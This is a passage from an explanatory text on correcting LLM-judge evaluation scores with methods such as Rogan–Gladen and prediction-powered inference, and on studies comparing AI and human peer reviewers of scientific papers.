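Some changes will happen without anyone noticing, so the expert should also keep reading a few randomly chosen papers that the judge has passed. At 25 papers a month, she would expect to find fewer than one flawed paper in three months if the rate was still 0.6%, and about four if it had risen to 5%.

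## Correcting scores for an evaluator's known errors

A judge that makes too many mistakes to decide about single papers can still help to estimate an overall share, such as the share of a journal's submissions that are flawed or the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. In the example of the 1,000 papers, the judge flagged 14% although only 5% were flawed. Anyone who knows that its sensitivity and specificity are both 90% can calculate the 5% from the 14%.

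An uncorrected score can be badly wrong even when the judge usually agrees with experts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows that a judge agreeing with experts on 85% of answers can put a chatbot's score 15 points too high or 15 points too low, depending on whether its mistakes favor the chatbot or count against it. The error can also differ between chatbots, so the raw scores could rank two of them in the wrong order even if one is really almost 30 points better. Collecting more verdicts makes the scores more precise but doesn't remove this error.

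### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

The correction reverses the formula given earlier for a grader's average score in training. If $\theta$ is the true share of flawed papers, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, then the share flagged is, on average,

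$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = (1-q_0) + (q_1+q_0-1)\,\theta$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, two rates that come from a study of AI reviewers of scientific papers, and it flags 10% of a journal's submissions. The corrected share is

$$\frac{0.10 + 0.968 - 1}{0.871 + 0.968 - 1} = \frac{0.068}{0.839} \approx 8.1\%$$

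The raw figure is too high because flaws are rare enough that the judge's false alarms outnumber the flaws it misses. If about 20% of the papers were flawed, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out. Above 20%, the judge would flag too few papers.

Now suppose the journal is in a new field, where the judge's specificity is really 93%. If it still flags 10% of the papers, only $0.030/0.801$, or 3.7%, are flawed. A drop of less than four points in specificity cuts the estimate by more than half. The same drop in sensitivity would only raise it from 8.1% to 8.5%, because sound papers outnumber flawed ones by about eleven to one. If specificity were below 90%, the formula would give a negative share, a clear sign that the error rates don't apply to these papers.

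The correction adjusts the estimated total but doesn't fix individual verdicts. Out of 1,000 submissions, the judge flags 100, and the corrected estimate is 81 flawed papers. The journal can't correct the verdicts by dropping 19 flags, because about 71 of the flags are right, 29 are false alarms, and the judge passed another 10 flawed papers. The formula uses only the number of flags, so it can't separate the right ones from the false ones. It can only give the probability that a flag is right, which is the same for every flag. That probability is 71% if the judge's specificity is 96.8%, but only 33% if the specificity is 93%.

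### Uncertain error rates

A journal knows its judge's error rates only from a calibration set, a collection of cases on which it has both the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Chance affects those rates as well as the share of papers flagged. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty in one formula:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}$$

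Here $n$ is the number of papers judged, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of sound and flawed papers in the calibration set. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, $J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. A low J makes the interval much wider.

The two rates in the example would result if the judge caught 27 of 31 flawed papers and passed 30 of 31 sound ones in a calibration set. The table shows how such a small set affects the uncertainty of the 8.1% estimate when the judge has read 1,000 submissions. The intervals include Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples.

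| Calibration set | 95% interval for the share of flawed papers |
|---|---|
| 31 flawed and 31 sound | 0% to 14.2% |
| 310 flawed and 310 sound | 4.7% to 11.1% |
| Error rates known exactly | 6.0% to 10.5% |

With the smallest calibration set, the journal learns little more than that most of its papers are sound. Running the judge on a million more submissions would lower the top of that interval only to about 13.7%. Extra expert verdicts help much more, particularly on sound papers. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the experts' effort, the best calibration set for this judge has between four and five sound papers for every flawed one.

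Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its opponents, using a tenth of the votes for calibration. The 95% intervals contained the true figure at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

An expert may do better to ignore the judge. Suppose she reads $m$ papers chosen at random. She can use them to measure the judge's error rates and then correct a huge number of its verdicts, or she can simply count the flawed papers among the $m$. If sensitivity and specificity both equal $q$, and $m$ is large, Lee and colleagues show that the corrected verdicts are more precise only if the true share lies in the range

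$$\frac{1}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4(2q-1)^2}}$$

If a judge is right 90% of the time on both flawed and sound papers, its corrected verdicts give a more precise estimate than counting the flawed papers the expert finds only when between 17% and 83% of papers are flawed. In the example where 5% of 1,000 papers were flawed, the expert would have to read about three times as many papers for the corrected verdicts to be as precise as counting. If the judge is right less than about 85% of the time, counting is more precise whatever the share of flawed papers. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on the Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough for correction to be more precise than counting, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark.

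### Prediction-powered inference

The expert doesn't have to choose between her own count and the judge's verdicts. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines the two without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The judge grades everything, experts grade a small random sample as well, and the average difference between them on the sample corrects the judge's overall figure:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p_{\text{rest}} + (\bar y - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

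where $\hat p_{\text{rest}}$ is the share of answers the judge accepts outside the sample, $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ is the share it accepts in the sample, and $\bar y$ is the share that the experts accept there.

In an invented example, a judge accepts 70% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. Experts and the judge also grade 200 further answers, chosen at random:

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong |
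|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 124 | 20 |
| Judge: wrong | 8 | 48 |

The judge accepts 72% of the sample and the experts accept 66%, so the judge's rate is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from the judge's 70% acceptance rate on the larger dataset gives a PPI estimate of 64%. This estimate is more precise than one based on the experts' verdicts alone because the judge and the experts usually agree, so the average difference between their verdicts varies less from sample to sample than the experts' average does.

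A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the experts' verdicts. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts', and here it is about 0.70. With the best value, PPI++ is never less precise than using the experts' verdicts alone, however bad the judge is.

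| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70.0% | 69.1% to 70.9% |
| Experts alone | 66.0% | 59.4% to 72.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 62.9% | 55.4% to 70.4% |
| PPI | 64.0% | 58.8% to 69.2% |
| PPI++ | 64.6% | 59.7% to 69.4% |

The interval from the judge's uncorrected scores is by far the narrowest and the least trustworthy, because it does not account for the judge's mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen interval is the widest, partly because the method uses a specificity measured on only 68 wrong answers and then divides by a J of 0.65.

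The order of the three corrections here is typical. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that for yes-or-no verdicts, no method of this general kind is more precise than PPI++ with the best $\lambda$. Both results require that the cases the experts grade are chosen purely at random.

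### When the calibration cases are different

The cases used to measure the judge's errors often differ from those it now evaluates, because the experts graded them earlier or somewhere else. This difference is called distribution shift. Lee and colleagues compare what has to stay the same for each correction to work. Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets. PPI requires the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the true ones to be the same, but this average usually changes when the share of correct answers changes.

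Suppose a judge accurately labels 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. On a calibration set where half the answers are correct, its mistakes cancel out and it accepts 50%, so PPI makes no correction. On a new set where 80% of the answers are correct, the judge accepts 74%, and PPI's estimate stays at 74%. Rogan–Gladen gives $(0.74 - 0.10)/0.80$, which equals the true 80%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the share of correct answers in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%.

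Rogan–Gladen has this advantage only if nothing else about the cases changes. Cases in a new field may also have subtler flaws or an unfamiliar style of writing, which changes the error rates, as when specificity fell from 96.8% to 93% in the first example. Lee and colleagues accept that length, style or type of question could have this effect. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, but this only helps with differences someone has thought of.

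The error rates can change even when the questions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a new model may answer in a different style or at greater length, and the judge's bias may depend on both. It recommends checking, for each new model, whether the corrected scores are still right on average. If they aren't, the researchers have to recalibrate or make no claim about the model's level of performance.

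A journal can avoid most of these problems by having its expert read a random sample of the submissions that the judge evaluates. PPI++ then works without any assumption about the judge's behaviour, so it is the better choice. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the journal has deliberately added flawed papers to the calibration set, because the set then has a much higher share of flawed papers than the submissions do.

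### One calibration set for several models

A company that compares many chatbots would like to measure its judge's error rates once and use them for every chatbot. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the error rates are the same for every chatbot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens if they differ.

Dividing by J magnifies errors. If J is 0.2 and the judge accepts 2 percentage points more of one chatbot's answers than its measured error rates predict, the corrected score is off by 10 points. PPI++ can't avoid this if it also uses another chatbot's calibration set. When the judge has the same error rates on both chatbots, the difference between their true scores is multiplied by J in the judge's scores. Only $\lambda = 1/J$ restores the full difference, and with that value PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

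Fiedler tested this on maths and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, comparing Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate sets | −3.7 | −0.2 |
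| PPI++, separate sets | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Someone who saw only that result would have been confident that the wrong model was better. The raw verdicts also put Gemma behind, but by much less. Rogan–Gladen with separate sets removed most of the bias, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points, even though it used twice as many expert verdicts. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points narrowly excluded the true value.

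The judge's J explains much of the failure in biology. It was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is hardly better than random guessing. In maths, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that the shared correction would fail. It still put Qwen clearly ahead when the two models were actually tied.

Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model with an interval, and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between models. This is sensible, although the maths result shows that passing the check isn't enough. The check also needs expert verdicts on every model's answers, which cancels part of the saving that sharing was meant to bring.

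### Setting bounds on the error rates

With very few expert verdicts, chance can make an evaluator's measured error rates implausibly good or bad. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by setting bounds on the error rates. Its method looks for the combination of true share, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that makes all the observed verdicts most probable, considering only error rates within those bounds.

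Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the expert verdicts. For each error rate, they find a range that contains the true rate with 75% probability, assuming every value was equally likely before seeing the verdicts. With 1 false alarm among 31 sound papers, the range is about 2% to 11%, and more expert verdicts would narrow it.

In tests, the method estimated how often one model misclassified toxic comments and how often another gave unsafe answers. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. A version with separate bounds for cases on which the judge was more or less confident had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative, which means that the typical error was only about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when expert verdicts were scarcest, as they would be in a small field.

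If the true error rate lies outside the bounds, the estimate is biased, and more data won't remove the bias while the bounds stay fixed. When flaws are rare, a wrong bound on false alarms biases the estimate far more than a wrong bound on sensitivity, for the same reason that specificity mattered so much in the first example. Bounds from an earlier field would be especially risky for this reason.

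### How many expert verdicts a judge can save

Better statistics can't get around the main limit on savings, which is how closely the judge's verdicts follow the true ones. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that $n$ expert verdicts, combined with any number of the judge's, are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

expert verdicts alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the example with 200 expert grades, $\rho^2$ is about 0.46, so they are worth at most about 370.

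The main theorem is the source of the limit mentioned earlier, that a judge no better than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the expert verdicts. Let $b$ be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and $A$ the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is right. Then

$$\text{if } 0.5 \le A \le b, \quad \text{then } \rho^2 \le 0.5$$

and the judge can at most double the value of the expert verdicts.

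A good model makes few mistakes for the judge to find. Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 answers, and the judge is right 90% of the time on correct and wrong answers alike. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers but also 90 of the 900 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Combined with this judge's scores, 200 expert verdicts are worth at most 328 expert verdicts used alone. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time but would save no expert verdicts.

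The theorem assumes that the judge and the experts both give yes-or-no verdicts, that the experts grade a random sample of the model's own answers, and that the correction method is right on average and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions. Sharing a calibration set between models can seem to beat the limit, but only because it adds the assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test. Shen and colleagues' method falls outside the theorem because it accepts some bias.

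The limit largely held in practice. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and on the 2023 chat questions, the best possible saving stayed below half except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below half. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat, but the saving from PPI++ still stayed within the limit when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

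A judge can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by more when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model it grades, for example, a set of expert verdicts can be as useful as one up to eight times as large, rather than twice as large, although the actual gain can be much smaller. In the computer architecture test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded answers using the official solutions, and its verdicts matched the experts' closely enough to make 100 expert verdicts as useful as up to about 260.

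## AI reviewers of scientific papers

Peer review is a harder test for a judge than grading exam answers, because a new paper comes with no official solution. Researchers have instead compared AI reviewers with conference decisions, asked authors and reviewers for their opinions, and, in one large study, had scientists rate each criticism separately. Ratings of individual criticisms are the most informative, because a review can match the conference's decision or be well liked even when its criticisms are wrong.

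### Why acceptance is a weak standard

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report these results for 882 papers from 2021:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects, or authors withdraw |
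|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects, or authors withdraw | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. On average, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement, so the committees shared some standards. Many of the disputed papers were borderline, and disagreement fell to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement.

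The two committees agreed on 77% of the papers. A judge that rejected every paper would also have agreed with each committee about 77% of the time, because both accepted so few. An AI reviewer that predicts 77% of a conference's decisions may therefore be as good as a second committee or no better than one that rejects every paper.

The first experiment, in 2014, had a similar result, with disagreement on 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked for the cause by splitting each reviewer's score into three parts:

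$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$, $f_i$ is the part that all of the paper's reviewers share, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. The shared and personal parts varied almost equally (variances of 1.28 and 1.27), so once generosity is removed, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

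This limits how well any judge can match the scores. In 2021, the two committees' average final scores had a correlation of 0.59. If the reviewers' personal opinions are random and equally variable across the committees, even a judge whose scores matched the shared part exactly would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.59}$, or about 0.77, with either committee's scores.

The part of their scores that reviewers share may not reflect quality either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they found almost no correlation (0.05) between the scores of 414 accepted papers and their citation counts. Scores did correlate with citations among the rejected papers they could trace, so they conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good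 ones. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's value, but they have the largest weight in SciTaste-Bench's reference formula.

### Agreement with conference decisions

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared three models with the reviewers of ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. They selected 300 submissions on similar topics, of which the conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks. Each model rated every paper once on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the median ratings:

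| | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Average of the human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none clearly separated papers accepted as talks from those accepted as posters. The human ratings did, as expected, since they helped determine the decisions. The models' failure is weak evidence against them because human committees also disagree about which papers to feature. When the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 picked papers for talks and other special presentations, one chose 29 and the other 25, and they agreed on only 3.

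The medians don't show how much the ratings of accepted and rejected papers overlap. A better measure is how often a randomly chosen accepted paper gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. The published test statistics imply 79% for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude, 69% for Gemini and 92% for the human average. These percentages assume 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez report 200 and 100, but their test statistics and P values are inconsistent with each other for samples that large.

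The models' ratings also can't be taken literally. On the conference's scale, a 6 means just above the acceptance threshold, so Gemini would have accepted at least half of the papers that ICLR rejected. An editor could set a higher cut-off for Gemini, but would need papers with known outcomes to choose it.

The accepted papers may also have had an advantage. The researchers removed the conference's decision from these papers' files, so the files were probably final versions that included improvements the reviewers had requested.

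### What authors and reviewers thought

The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It used GPT-5 in stages to check features such as each paper's argument, experiments and mathematics, and cost less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews were clearly labelled, contained no scores and replaced no human reviewer.

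Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 voluntary survey responses, rating reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria. The AI reviews had higher average ratings than the human ones on six criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising new points (by 0.61). But respondents thought the AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues, made more technical errors and gave more unhelpful suggestions, which were the other three criteria.

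These are opinions, and nobody checked whether the technical errors were real. The mix of raters also differed, with authors giving 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors gave every review 0 and committee members gave every review 1, the AI reviews would lead by more than a third of a point even if the two kinds of review were equally good. The preference also appeared among authors alone, so the different mix of raters can't explain all of it.

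Biswas and colleagues also ran a more objective test, in which a model inserted 783 errors, one at a time, into copies of 120 published papers. The AAAI system identified 64% of the errors in its reviews, compared with 43% for GPT-5 with a single prompt. The system caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of those about a paper's significance. The 64% is an estimate of sensitivity, although the errors were artificial and another model decided whether each review had identified them. The test doesn't measure specificity, so a reviewer that criticised everything could have done well.

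### Rating every criticism separately

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used scientists' ratings of individual criticisms as the standard, rather than acceptance. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Each scientist rated criticisms of papers from a subfield they knew.

The human criticisms came from the journals' first-round reviews, with at most three reviewers per paper. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model could read the manuscript, its supplementary files and its code, and could search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Each model could give at most five criticisms, starting with the most important.

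The scientists rated each criticism in three steps:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any doubt counted as a no.
2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism met all three criteria if it was correct, had the highest level of significance and came with enough evidence.

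Two scientists independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers, which shows how far they agreed:

| Question | Criticisms | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues rely on AC1 and call the agreement on correctness and evidence almost perfect. That description is too generous if the aim is to identify wrong criticisms, which were rare. If both scientists marked about the same number of criticisms as wrong, the raw agreement and kappa imply that when one marked a criticism as wrong, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time.

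Random disagreements matter less for the averages, but a bias for or against AI would distort them. The scientists could easily tell which criticisms were AI-generated, because these had a distinctive format, with a claim followed by quotations and comments, and the rating form had questions specifically about the AI reviewers.

#### The results

After rating a paper's reviews, each scientist also picked the paper's best and worst human reviewers. The table shows averages over papers, with significance scored from 0 to 2.

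| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Met all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong nearly twice as often as the top-rated human, but a larger share of its criticisms met all three criteria. On the papers where the two could be compared, its share was 11.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 3 to 20). The differences between the top-rated human and both Claude and Gemini on this measure could be due to chance. All three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human on this measure. The abstract says they did so on every dimension, but the differences in correctness could be due to chance, and Gemini scored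 slightly lower than the lowest-rated human on evidence.

The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for AI. A reviewer who lists only the most important problems will have a higher share of significant ones than one who also lists typos. The scientists gave top-rated human reviewers 544 ratings that met all three criteria and gave GPT-5.2 259, so the best human review of a paper contained about twice as many fully useful criticisms as GPT-5.2's.

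The scientists' overall verdicts were also less favourable to GPT-5.2 than the 60.0% figure. They thought its review was at least as good as the best of up to three specialists' reviews in 48.6% of cases, which is still impressive, and at least as good as the worst in 73.4%.

#### Results by discipline

Of the 82 papers, 38 are from the physical sciences, 30 from the biological sciences and 14 from the health sciences. Neither the main results nor the statistical appendix gives separate figures for these groups.

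Fourteen health papers would be too few to support a conclusion. The difference between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human varied so much from paper to paper that an average over 14 papers would have a margin of error of about ±23 points. With 38 physical science papers, the margin would still be about ±13 points, which is larger than GPT-5.2's lead. An 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size would require about 90 health papers. The 14 papers are also spread over five subject categories, including neurology and cancer research, and toxicology isn't one of the study's 27 categories.

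### What a subfield treats as normal

The scientists could also comment on the reviews, and 260 of their comments described a weakness of the AI reviewers. The most common weakness, described in 54 comments, was ignorance of what a subfield treats as normal. Another 46 comments said a criticism was too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Because the comments were optional, these numbers show which complaints were common but not how often the AI reviewers made each mistake.

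One example is a particle physics paper from the LHCb experiment at CERN. The physicists measured a signal by fitting a curve to their data, with part of the curve's shape fixed from simulations. GPT-5.2 wrote that the paper didn't list the fixed values or provide the full statistical model, so nobody outside the experiment could reproduce the analysis.

The expert agreed that this information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant. CERN keeps such material internally, and authors publish it only in exceptional cases. GPT-5.2 correctly identified the omission but treated it as a serious flaw, although such omissions are normal for papers in this field.

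In ecology, too, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper for making global projections from models in which farm yields and other measured factors explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The expert replied that 36% is impressive in ecology, where many other things affect the result. A chemist might reasonably consider the same figure poor.

Mistakes like these lower a reviewer's specificity even when every statement in the review is true. An editor without specialist knowledge would have trouble noticing them. Another common mistake, found in 37 comments, is to complain that a paper lacks something it contains. Gemini, for example, complained that a brain imaging paper didn't describe its imaging methods, when the description was there but had no heading. This kind of mistake is much easier to catch, because anyone can search the paper.

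A field's norms can also be bad, and an outsider may be right to question them. When GPT-5.2 criticised a paper on bacterial communities for claiming too much, the expert said specialists wouldn't read the claim so broadly but still called the request for clearer limits "harsh, but correct". An editor can use such criticism by having a specialist decide how serious it is. Whether to change a field's rules about sharing data is a separate question from whether to publish one paper.

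The AI reviewers were often more thorough than people at routine checks. The scientists praised them for their attention to statistics in 45 comments and for reading the authors' code in 28. One expert admitted to rarely checking code because it takes too long.

### Checking the judge of overlap

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. They had about 65,000 pairs of criticisms to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 as a judge. They tested it on 164 pairs that they had labelled with the help of the scientists' comments. It correctly classified 61 of the 70 matching pairs and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs, which gives the sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8% used in the earlier example of the Rogan–Gladen correction.

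After that correction, about 21% of the pairs from two different AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. The test supports the AI figure much better than the human one, because none of the test's 164 pairs came from two human reviewers. If the judge's specificity on human pairs were 100%, the human figure would be about 7%, and if it were 94%, the figure would be zero. Both are well below 21%, so the conclusion that AI pairs match more often doesn't depend on the exact specificity.

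The gap still exaggerates how much more the models repeat one another than people do, because the share of matching pairs falls as reviews get longer. Suppose two people each make nine criticisms and have three in common. Of the 81 possible pairs, 3 match, or 4%. If two models each make four criticisms and have three in common, 3 of 16 pairs match, or 19%. That is a fivefold difference, but the models repeat 75% of each other's criticisms and the people 33%, so the real difference is about twofold.

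The study's own counts show a similar pattern. Two AI reviewers averaged between three and four matching pairs per paper, and two human reviewers averaged about three. The AI reviews were much shorter, so a larger share of their content overlapped. This may be partly because all three models had the same instructions, while editors often choose reviewers with different expertise.

### Checking the stand-in for the scientists

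Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be expensive. Kim and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could rate the criticisms instead, using the 908 that two scientists had rated. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about as often as they agreed with each other:

| Question | Two scientists | Claude Opus 4.7 and the scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 85.8% | 87.9% |
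| How significant? | 59.9% | 56.7% |
| Enough evidence? | 88.0% | 85.6% |

Claude's agreement with the scientists is weak evidence that it can identify bad criticisms. The scientists marked about 88% of all criticisms as correct, so a baseline that marked every criticism as correct would agree with them about as often as Claude did. A baseline that always rated the evidence as sufficient would agree with the scientists' ratings of evidence about 93% of the time, which is more often than Claude did.

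Kim and colleagues went on to build a benchmark, PeerReview Bench, in which a model gives the ratings. It covers 78 papers and includes new reviews from the three models that the scientists had rated. The table shows the share of each model's criticisms that met all three criteria:

| AI reviewer | Rated by scientists | Rated by the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
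| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The stand-in ranked the three models in the same order as the scientists did, but it scored GPT-5.2 far more generously than Gemini. The slightly different set of papers and the newer version of the reviewing software are unlikely to explain the 29-point gap. Part of the reason may be that the stand-in is too lenient toward technically detailed criticisms, which Kim and colleagues list among its faults.

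The benchmark may therefore be useful for choosing which AI reviewers to test with real experts, although three models are too few to show that its rankings are reliable. Its percentages can't replace the scientists' ratings. The researchers also claim that 95.5% of the criticisms from their own public tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, are correct, significant and well supported, but that figure can't replace scientists' ratings either, because it comes from the stand-in.

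### Which reviewing decisions the evidence covers

The evidence is strongest for using an AI review as extra advice to an author or editor who decides what to do with each criticism. In the Nature-family study, about 26% of the AI criticisms made points that were not in the human reviews, and the scientists marked 82% of these as correct. The reader still has to check each criticism. If GPT-5.2's mistakes are independent, a review with four criticisms has about a 45% chance of containing at least one that is wrong.

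There is some evidence for replacing one of several human reviewers with an AI. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as a second human reviewer (26%). An editor would therefore lose little in the range of criticisms, at least on average. But nobody has tested whether editors make equally good decisions when an AI replaces a reviewer, and the AI review may be wrong about which problems are serious. The AAAI pilot didn't test replacement, because every paper kept its human reviewers.

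Replacing all the human reviewers has much less support. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer criticised, but made only 46% of the human criticisms. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason not to replace a human panel. The 46% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those criticisms three other people would have made. The stronger reason is that the models make many of the same criticisms as each other, and probably miss some of the same problems.

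None of these studies shows that an AI reviewer can reject papers by itself. *Nature* and its related journals eventually published all 82 papers in the scientists' study, so it can't be used to test rejections. The ICLR study does include rejected papers, but its standard is the decisions of a single conference. A journal that wanted to automate rejections would need to validate the AI reviewer on its own rejected and published papers.

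The evidence is also too weak to justify letting an AI reviewer choose the best papers. None of the three models in the ICLR study could distinguish papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, and the NeurIPS committees barely agreed on that choice. A journal that wants to use AI for this would first have to define "best" clearly enough for its own experts to agree on which papers qualify.

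## Confidence outside the tested area

If no study has covered an editor's field, the editor might rely on the judge's own confidence. If the judge attaches a probability to each verdict, the editor could act on verdicts given at 95% and have an expert check the rest. This works only if verdicts at 95% are right about as often in the new field as in fields where the judge has been tested, and establishing that requires some expert verdicts from the new field.

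### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a journal asks a judge for the probability that each paper has a serious flaw. The journal can use these scores to rank the papers if flawed papers tend to score higher than sound ones, but it can treat the scores as probabilities only if they are calibrated.

A judge can still rank papers well in a new field but lose its calibration. Suppose it gives every paper either an 80% or a 20% chance of a flaw, and the journal tests it on 1,000 papers, half of them flawed. In the new field the judge recognises flaws just as well, but only 10% of papers are flawed.

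| | Tested field | New field |
|---|---|---|
| Papers given 80% | 500 | 260 |
| Flawed papers among them | 400 (80%) | 80 (31%) |
| Papers given 20% | 500 | 740 |
| Flawed papers among them | 100 (20%) | 20 (2.7%) |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

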